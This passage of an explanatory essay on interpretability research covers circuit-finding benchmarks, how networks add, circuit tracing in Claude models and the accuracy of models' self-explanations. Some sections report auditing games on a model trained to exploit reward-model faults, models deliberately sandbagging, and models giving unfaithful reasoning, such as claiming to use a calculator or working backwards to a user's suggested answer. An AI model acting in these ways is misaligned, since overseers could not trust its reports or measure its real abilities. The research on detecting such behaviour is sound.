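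### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can test a method of analysis by building a neural network that works in a chosen way and counting how many of its parts the method identifies correctly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds such networks by translating short programs into the weights of a transformer. A transformer handles a text as a row of positions. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers process each position separately.

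One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an ordinary layer first writes 1 at every position that holds an "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention layer then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. The network keeps the 1s and 0s and the averages in separate places in its working memory, so anyone who has the program can say exactly what each part does.

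These networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity has its own space, whereas quantities in trained networks often seem to share space. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of 121 compiled transformers, warns against developing new methods on them for this reason. A method might succeed merely by looking for nonzero weights.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the networks more realistic while keeping the known answer. They trained new networks to copy the compiled ones on the inside as well as in their replies. The training works as follows:

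1. Assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one.
2. Run both networks on one input, but replace the value of a matched part with the value it would have had for a second input. Train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Make the same kind of replacement in a part of the new network that has no counterpart. Train the network so that its output does not change.

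The last step is needed because the unmatched parts might otherwise contribute to the computation. The resulting networks have weights much like those of normally trained ones, and the collection contains 86 of them. However, the known answer gives only the parts involved and their roles, not how the weights inside each part carry out its role. Also, when Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of giving them values from another input, some parts outside the supposed circuit affected the output. They note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable, but admit that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

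### How much of the known circuit the methods find

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent scores, on 16 networks of this kind set aside for testing. The methods had to find the connections that belong to the circuit. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that hardly matter. Edge attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every removal at once, and a refined version averages several such estimates. Subnetwork probing trains a set of switches to turn off as much of the network as possible without spoiling its behaviour.

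| Method | Ranking score | Share of chosen connections that are correct | Share of true connections found | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% | 0.956 |
| Edge attribution patching, refined | 0.975 | 58% | 58% | 0.945 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.960 | 60% | 59% | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.855 | 50% | 47% | 0.952 |

The ranking score is the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the next two columns, each method could choose no more connections than the true circuit contains. The last column shows how much of the network's performance the chosen circuits preserve, averaged over many circuit sizes. The figures in that column are means over the 16 networks, and the others are medians.

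No method typically found more than 59 per cent of the true connections within the size limit, even though the ranking scores were almost perfect. This is because true connections are rare. If 15 of a network's 260 connections belong to the circuit, a ranking score of 0.979 still leaves about five false connections above an average true one, so the top 15 will probably include several mistakes. Tan and colleagues' own method, a network that learns from solved cases what circuits look like, found 46 per cent.

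The last column matters because, when nobody knows a network's workings, researchers have to judge a circuit largely by whether it preserves behaviour. Subnetwork probing preserved performance almost as well as ACDC but found the fewest true connections in the table. Plain edge attribution patching found the most true connections but preserved performance worst. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that measured performance also depends on whether researchers replace the rest of the network with zeros, averages or values from another input, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

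Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 networks, but 48 of them have the same circuits as eight others, so Tan and colleagues left those 48 out. Combining methods may improve on the scores in the table. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining methods was among the most effective approaches to finding circuits in a competition on real language models, though the judges there could score only behaviour.

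### Many explanations for one network

So far, the scoring has assumed that each network has one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, tests this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

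A network can compute exclusive or in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network it did so.

They first listed every part of the network that could do the whole job by itself, and found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its units as logical operations, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in all. A unit can have more than one reading. Suppose it adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "true", the unit computes "or"; if we count only 2, it computes "and". Both readings describe the unit correctly, and the other units determine whether either fits into an account of the whole circuit.

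The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for parts of the network that might carry out each one. A match counted only if changing a step of the procedure and changing the corresponding units always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope of understanding networks that do many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each performed those layers' part of the task perfectly.

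Some of the 85 circuits are probably not serious candidates for explaining how the network works. A circuit that can produce the right output alone may not be the one that produces it in the full network, just as a hospital's spare generator could power the building but normally doesn't. A stricter test would also require that the parts left out make no difference. This argument is weaker for the 159 matches, because the researchers found those by intervening in the complete network.

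Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters if an explanation is unique. If two explanations predict the same outputs and are equally useful for controlling the network, an engineer may not care which she has. The two explanations disagree only about how the network does its job. Nobody disputes the weights, which determine everything the network does, and the rival explanations are different ways of summarising them in terms people can follow.

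Building a network from a program ensures that the program is a correct explanation of the network, but not that it is the only one. A method tested on compiled networks may therefore score lower for finding a different explanation that is just as good. The third step in Gupta and colleagues' training should reduce this problem by making the other parts of the network irrelevant, though nobody has counted the alternative explanations that remain.

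### Searching for a trained-in objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tested people rather than algorithms. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second program that scores replies roughly as a person would. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these faults. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores and not just a list of habits.

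Four teams who did not know the model's objective investigated it for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

Access seems to have decided the result, but the experiment can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both. The training data may well have mattered more, since it included documents that described the faults in plain words, much as design notes describe a program. Only one team worked without this access, so the difference in results could also have come partly from the people on the teams.

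The successful teams used several techniques, including unusual prompts, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then try to label the features. Such features did less well in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods for finding where a language model represents a particular quantity or concept. They were no better than the model's raw units, and a method that used labelled examples of the concept did best. But a team searching for an unknown objective has no labelled examples, so a rough list of features may still give it a place to start.

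Later games have used AI systems as investigators. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent based on its model Claude found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. In early 2026 researchers released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only sent the models messages, although tools that examined the models' internal states sometimes helped. This suggests that the fourth team's failure does not apply to every hidden behaviour, and that a habit that shows in a model's replies is easier to find from outside than the aim behind it.

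*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which the investigators did worse. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

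### From known systems to unknown ones

Gupta and colleagues treat their networks as a worst case for the methods: a method that fails on such small, simple networks will not give accurate circuits in the largest language models. This is usually a fair inference, but a known system can have peculiarities. Their networks trained to perfect scores, which left the gradients very small, and they suspect that this hurt the methods that depend on gradients. They did not test sparse autoencoders, because each network does only one task and has too few features for a meaningful result. A failure on a known system therefore counts heavily against a method unless someone can explain the failure by a property of that system that the real target lacks.

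Success in these games is harder to carry over to other models. Three successes out of four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Players can also guess that there is something to find, whereas most models that a developer checks may have no hidden objective. Suppose that one model in a hundred has one, and that a method detects three quarters of these but also wrongly flags one in ten of the others. Of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be right. A trial can't reveal this problem if every model in it has something hidden, so it was useful that the sandbagging game included models that weren't sandbagging.

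These trials are also biased toward systems with short explanations, and better test sets can't fully remove that bias. To score a method against known workings, somebody must be able to write those workings down, so every system in the trials has a short explanation by design. A network that nobody designed may have no explanation much shorter than its weights. High scores on compiled transformers would be good evidence that a method finds a simple mechanism when there is one, but not that such a network contains one.

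When a network's workings are unknown, these trials are most useful for deciding which methods' proposals to test further. If a method that has done well on known systems suggests that part of the network is an adder, researchers can change one of the digits entering that part and predict the new sum before they run the network. A correct prediction would support the proposal even if the method had found only half the connections in a test set.

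## What has been recovered from trained neural networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something like an adder that nobody had designed inside a trained network. They trained small transformers to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They then worked out from the weights and activations how the networks did it. Their main network has one attention layer and one layer of 512 units, with about 226,000 weights in total, calculated from its published dimensions. Their explanation is still one of the fullest anyone has given of a trained network.

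### Addition on a circle

Numbers can be added modulo 12 by adding angles on a clock face. If the numbers 0 to 11 are placed around a circle, 30 degrees apart, then 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees. The number at 60 degrees is 2, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12.

The network does not store angles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle, and it adds the angles by a rule from school trigonometry. With 12 numbers, the sum 8 + 6 would go like this:

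1. The network looks up the coordinates of each number. For 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87, and for 6 they are −1 and 0.
2. The attention layer and the units combine them. The cosine of the summed angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, or 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The sine is the sine of each angle times the cosine of the other, added together, or 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees.
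3. The last layer gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the point just found. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the circle, scores −1. The highest score wins.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles at once. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn around one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn around the others. The right answer scores 1 on all five, while a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and its neighbours about −2.

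Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with values calculated from the formula, and the error rose by only 3 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. The error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five circles from the final scores, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five circles. When they deleted the ten directions in the units' activity that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had guessed evenly among the 113 answers.

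So the proposed mechanism is enough to perform the task, and the network depends on it. Many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for "exclusive or" met only the first condition. The account is still incomplete, because the formula leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained and does not fit 79 units well.

Inspection also revealed learning that testing could not detect. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but kept getting the others wrong for thousands of rounds of training, then quickly learned them too, a pattern known as grokking. The circles had been forming since about round 1,400, though a tester at round 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples. The late improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. But the researchers could see this only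 because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which circles to look for.

### Other ways to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method.

The second method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, uses the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and 1 and 7 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The networks compensate by using several circles,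 since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

The angle-adding method requires the network to multiply two inputs, which attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues trained a network with fixed attention, it learned the Pizza method, which does not need this multiplication. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of a method side by side or used something more complicated.

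Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation, but the angle-adding formula, which does not describe what this network does, still explained about 75 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the angle-adding formula might have taken 75 per cent for a rough success.

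People may disagree about whether these are really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract description that covers the various solutions. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the more detailed description.

Multiplication at first seemed much harder to understand than addition. Earlier studies had broken the network's activity into waves, as Nanda and colleagues did, and found every frequency present, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the choice of waves, which suited addition. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is the second power of 3, and 6 is the third. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The fifth power of 3 is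 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 6. When the researchers listed the numbers in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

Turing warned that failing to find a system's laws does not show that it has none. In this case, investigators could inspect every weight and still missed a short rule because they looked for it with the wrong mathematics.

### From units to features

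Language models are much harder to analyse, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart on a graph of the two activations. If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it, but neither unit represents a concept by itself.

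Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic's researchers developed to deal with this problem. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. It works as follows:

1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers of units do, using a long list of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For Haiku the list had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active for each word or part of a word.
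2. Label the features. A researcher looks at passages of text in which a feature is most active, and at the words it makes more likely, and gives it a name such as "Texas".
3. Choose one prompt and run the model on it. Hold the attention layers at the settings they had on that run, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. With attention held fixed, each contribution is an activation multiplied by a constant, and a feature's total input is simply the sum of its contributions.
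5. Discard the weak connections, because even a short prompt can produce millions. This usually cuts the number of items in the diagram by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress the chosen features, and see whether the effects match the diagram.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the substitute network, not the model. The corrections guarantee that the substitute gives the same output as the model on the chosen prompt, so this match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

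### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It may have memorised this from similar sentences, or it may combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both would produce the same answer, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to find out which it was.

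In their diagram, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital city. The "Texas" group and the "say a capital" group both feed a "say Austin" group, which produces the answer. The diagram also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like a memorised association.

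The researchers then suppressed the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

In their best test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. In the Dallas sentence, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The sentence doesn't mention California or Sacramento, so this is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. Similar substitutions worked for places that are not American states, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

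So the model combines two facts here, alongside a shortcut. The researchers can explain the main steps and predict what happens when they change one. The diagram does not show why the attention layers carried the information about Dallas to the end of the sentence, because the method takes attention as given. A single example also does not show how often the model combines facts this way.

The method can also contradict what its users expect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to show that a model does not plan its rhymes. The researchers found that the model often activates features for a possible rhyming word before it starts the line. When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

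### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found the diagrams satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and warn that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure depends on which prompts they happened to choose and on what satisfied them, so it does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

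Ameisen and colleagues found that the substitute network's features missed 11.5 per cent of the activity they were meant to reproduce in the small model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku. Without the corrections, the small model's substitute chose the same next word, or part of a word, as the model on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out cases in which the model was more than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. When the researchers made the same change in the model and in its corrected substitute, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over the following layers.

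The method fails completely on some prompts. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses option B, 1945. The diagram shows only that a feature had marked B as correct. The model identified the right date through attention, which the diagram does not explain. The model also refused a request with scrambled spelling, but the researchers could not trace why, because almost everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was correction.

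Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each arithmetic feature was active, and found that they had mislabelled several. One they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Nobody can list all the relevant inputs for features about refusal or politeness, so similar mistakes there could easily go unnoticed. Features can also be narrower than people want. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

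In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that this analysis took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words. Two months later it released its tools for use on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Anthropic, 2025), so other groups no longer had to build their own.

### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can train a network to have simpler connections instead of trying to untangle a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so that each unit has only a few connections.

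One of the tasks was to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers found a circuit for this that a person can follow in a minute. One unit detects quotation marks, and another registers whether the mark is single or double. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

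On average, the circuits in these networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predict text about equally well. The researchers checked that each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network removed, and that the network did badly on the task without the circuit. But the tasks were simple and the networks small. The method became difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many weights. A sparse network also needs more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same ability. The researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse network and those of an existing ordinary one, which may eventually let them use the readable sparse network to explain the ordinary one.

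*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a short explanation can describe what each weight in a network does. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse networks, a sparse and an ordinary network trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks passed, far more than in the ordinary ones. These explanations are the nearest thing yet to the comments that programmers leave in code. But each explanation covers only one weight, so someone who has read them all may still not know how the weights work together.

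### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) looks instead for one kind of content throughout a model, using a new tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages such effects over many contexts to find which concepts the current activations are "poised to verbalize", whether or not the model goes on to mention them (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). In the Dallas sentence, the lens would probably show "Texas".

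The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. They report that the model can describe its contents, bring a concept into it when asked, and use it for the steps of silent reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired the comparison. According to that theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning.

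The lens selects representations for their effect on what the model says, so it is not very surprising that the model can report what is in the J-space. The finding that these representations also carry unspoken steps of reasoning is more informative, because the definition of the J-space does not guarantee it. According to the researchers, most processing happens outside the J-space, so even a perfect reading of the J-space would leave most of the model unexplained. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Claude.

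### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation they should seek. velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in April 2025 called our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Weizenbaum had made a similar complaint about programs that people wrote by hand, but nobody wrote the parts of a trained network. Amodei wanted interpretability research to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027, a demanding goal that does not require explaining every weight.

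Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, defends the larger aim of understanding networks completely. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that people who understand a mechanism can find the cause of a fault rather than rely on patching its symptoms. The addition networks show why this could matter, since two of them may give the same answers by different methods, and only someone who knows the methods can predict how each network will behave when part of it is damaged.

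By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose leader was also first author on the study of addition modulo 113, had largely given up on complete reverse engineering by the end of 2025. It turned to problems on which it could measure progress and used the simplest method that worked. In March of that year the team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool consisting of a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

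In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compared large networks to the weather and the brain, which people study through large-scale patterns without following every part. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and recommended starting with patterns across the whole network and then working down to the details.

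The argument from compression is convincing for a complete account of a language model, because much of what such a model stores has no short description. It has to represent separately that Austin is the capital of Texas and that Sacramento is the capital of California, and no theory can replace that list. But the procedure for combining "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin" may be short, and may also work for many other places. The explanation of the addition network takes a few lines and covers nearly everything that its 226,000 weights do, though that network has only one task and a simple rule for doing it. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about whole models, but the individual mechanisms inside them may still be explainable. The theorems on the hardness of finding circuits do not settle whether they are, because they concern the worst cases.

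How much explanation someone needs also depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to flag dangerous requests can test a probe on examples and ignore the rest of the network. Guaranteeing that a model will never do a certain thing requires accounting for the whole network, because any unexplained part might do it. As with the hospital pump, an engineer who wants such a guarantee may do better to limit what the model's outputs can cause than to wait for a full account of how the model produces them.

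### Asking the model

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, a source of evidence that no earlier machine offered. After tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had done the sum.

The model adds the two numbers along several paths at once. One path estimates the answer as about 92. Another handles only the last digits, and in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The answer is 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91, so the account is not exact.

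When they asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model, only the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped its adding by whether the answer was right, and its explanations by how people explain sums.

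Turing's man at the blackboard can correctly describe his method because he follows it on the board, but Haiku answered in a single word and gave its explanation afterwards. A model that writes out its steps before answering is more like the man, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. The written steps can therefore be part of how the model gets its answer, but they need not be.

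Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of a model's written reasoning. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and its features showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it said. In the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, but they note that their method could have missed one.

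The other time, the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got about 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the diagram showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When they made similar suggestions about the square root, the model still found that the root of 64 is 8.

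Three examples are too few to show how often such accounts are accurate, but researchers can get some idea from a test that needs no access to the weights. They ask a question with and without a hint. If adding the hint changes the answer to the one it suggests, the hint must have had an effect, and they can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. These rates are low, but a model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, and a long calculation may be harder to do without writing down the real steps. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may mention hints more or less often.

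Models can sometimes report on their internal states. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey described experiments in which he added the activation pattern for a particular concept to a model while it ran, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. The text given to the model did not reveal the concept, so some of its reports must depend on its internal state. But it missed most of the injected concepts, so an observer could not rely on its reports alone to find them.

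The J-space may help explain this unevenness. If it holds the contents that a model can put into words, then a model should describe a step such as "Texas" more accurately than the parallel paths it uses to add numbers, which may lie largely outside the J-space. Nobody has yet shown that models describe steps inside the J-space more accurately than steps outside it, but researchers could test this by tracing many answers and comparing each trace with the model's own account.

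Until then, a model's explanation is most useful for suggesting where to look. Getting an explanation takes almost no effort, whereas a diagram takes hours, and the explanation can include a step that researchers then try to find and alter. They still need to do this check, because an inaccurate explanation can read exactly like an accurate one, and a model may also have learned to conceal its reasons.

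## Whether a machine still seems intelligent once its rules are found

Explaining how a machine works can lower people's opinion of it. Someone who learns that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a stored fact about last digits may find its arithmetic less impressive, even though its answers are just as good. Turing noticed this reaction in 1948 and thought it showed something about the word "intelligent".

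### Turing's remarks of 1948 and 1952

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Whether we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to think it intelligent. Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules. Turing added that we feel just as little temptation when behaviour seems to have no plan behind it. A machine that printed random digits would be an example.

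Turing then described a small experiment, the earliest form of the imitation game. A rather poor chess player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or a person working out a program's moves on paper. Turing wrote that the first player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. He had tried a rougher version but did not say how many games he had arranged, so his report is only an anecdote. A strong player might have spoiled the experiment by inferring the program's rules from its moves.

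Turing returned to the subject in a radio discussion with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952 (Turing Archive, catalogue entry for the script, *AMT/B/6*). No recording survives (Hodges, *The Turing Test, 1950*, The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook), so the wording comes from the script. After sketching how a machine might come to see an analogy, Turing said he expected listeners to accept that a machine could do this but still refuse to call it thinking. Once people see cause and effect at work in a brain, he said, they regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work". He added that one might then be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

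Jefferson took this to mean that nobody knows the wiring of the brain. Turing said he meant something else, since engineers know the wiring of their computer and it still sometimes does something odd and unexpected. They could have predicted it in principle, but that is usually too much trouble. So a person can know all of a machine's rules and still not know what it will do, as with the Collatz loop.

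Newman granted that people are disappointed to learn that computers only add, multiply and use the results to choose the next step. But he thought people who conclude from this that computers can't be thinking are assuming what they need to prove. Someone who looks through binoculars at the pictures in the old churches of Ravenna sees little coloured stones with cement between them, but the stones still form pictures.

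### Lovelace's objection and the surprised programmer

A century earlier, Ada Lovelace had given a reason for crediting the programmer with everything a machine does. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that it had no pretensions "to originate anything" but could do whatever we know how to order it to do.

Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in 1950 that she had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but that this did not show that Babbage's Analytical Engine couldn't. With enough storage and speed, the Engine could have imitated any digital computer. If some digital computer can originate things, the Engine could have been programmed to do the same.

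He also considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had rushed his calculations of what they would do and made mistakes. He suspected that people believe otherwise because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. If that assumption were true, nobody who knew a program's rules could learn anything by running it.

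In the 1952 discussion, Newman gave the example of a program that tries a random first move in a chess problem and works through the replies. When it finds the winning move, it rewrites its instructions to play that move from then on. The programmer knew how to order the search but did not know what solution the machine would find.

This answers the claim about surprise well, but it answers Lovelace less well. The Collatz loop also surprises most people, yet nobody credits it with an original idea. Turing expected critics to attribute his surprise to a creative act of his own. He replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us, but that doesn't explain why only some surprises count in a machine's favour. He set a higher standard in a 1951 radio talk, saying that if a program led to something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the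 machine had originated it.

The learning machine gives Turing a better case. He wrote that people programming an ordinary calculation aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and achieve this only with a struggle. The teacher of his child machine works without such a picture and knows little of what happens inside. Turing therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. The network that adds on circles is a clear counterexample, because the researchers knew how to order the training but had not told the network to use circles.

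Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, draws a general criterion from these remarks in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022). On her reading, a computer is the origin of its own actions if it appears so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience. The teacher's ignorance is one of the normal conditions for this judgement.

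Whether anyone knows how a network works seems irrelevant to whether it originated its method. Nanda and colleagues eventually worked out how their network adds, but training had still produced the method without anyone designing it. So if the network deserved credit for originating the method before they explained it, it still does.

### "I could have written that"

In 1966, Weizenbaum published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, in its best-known version as a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. For example, a rule for "I am" might put whatever followed those words after "How long have you been". A user who typed "I am unhappy" would then get a question that seemed sympathetic, but the same rule would turn "I am Belgian" into "How long have you been Belgian?"

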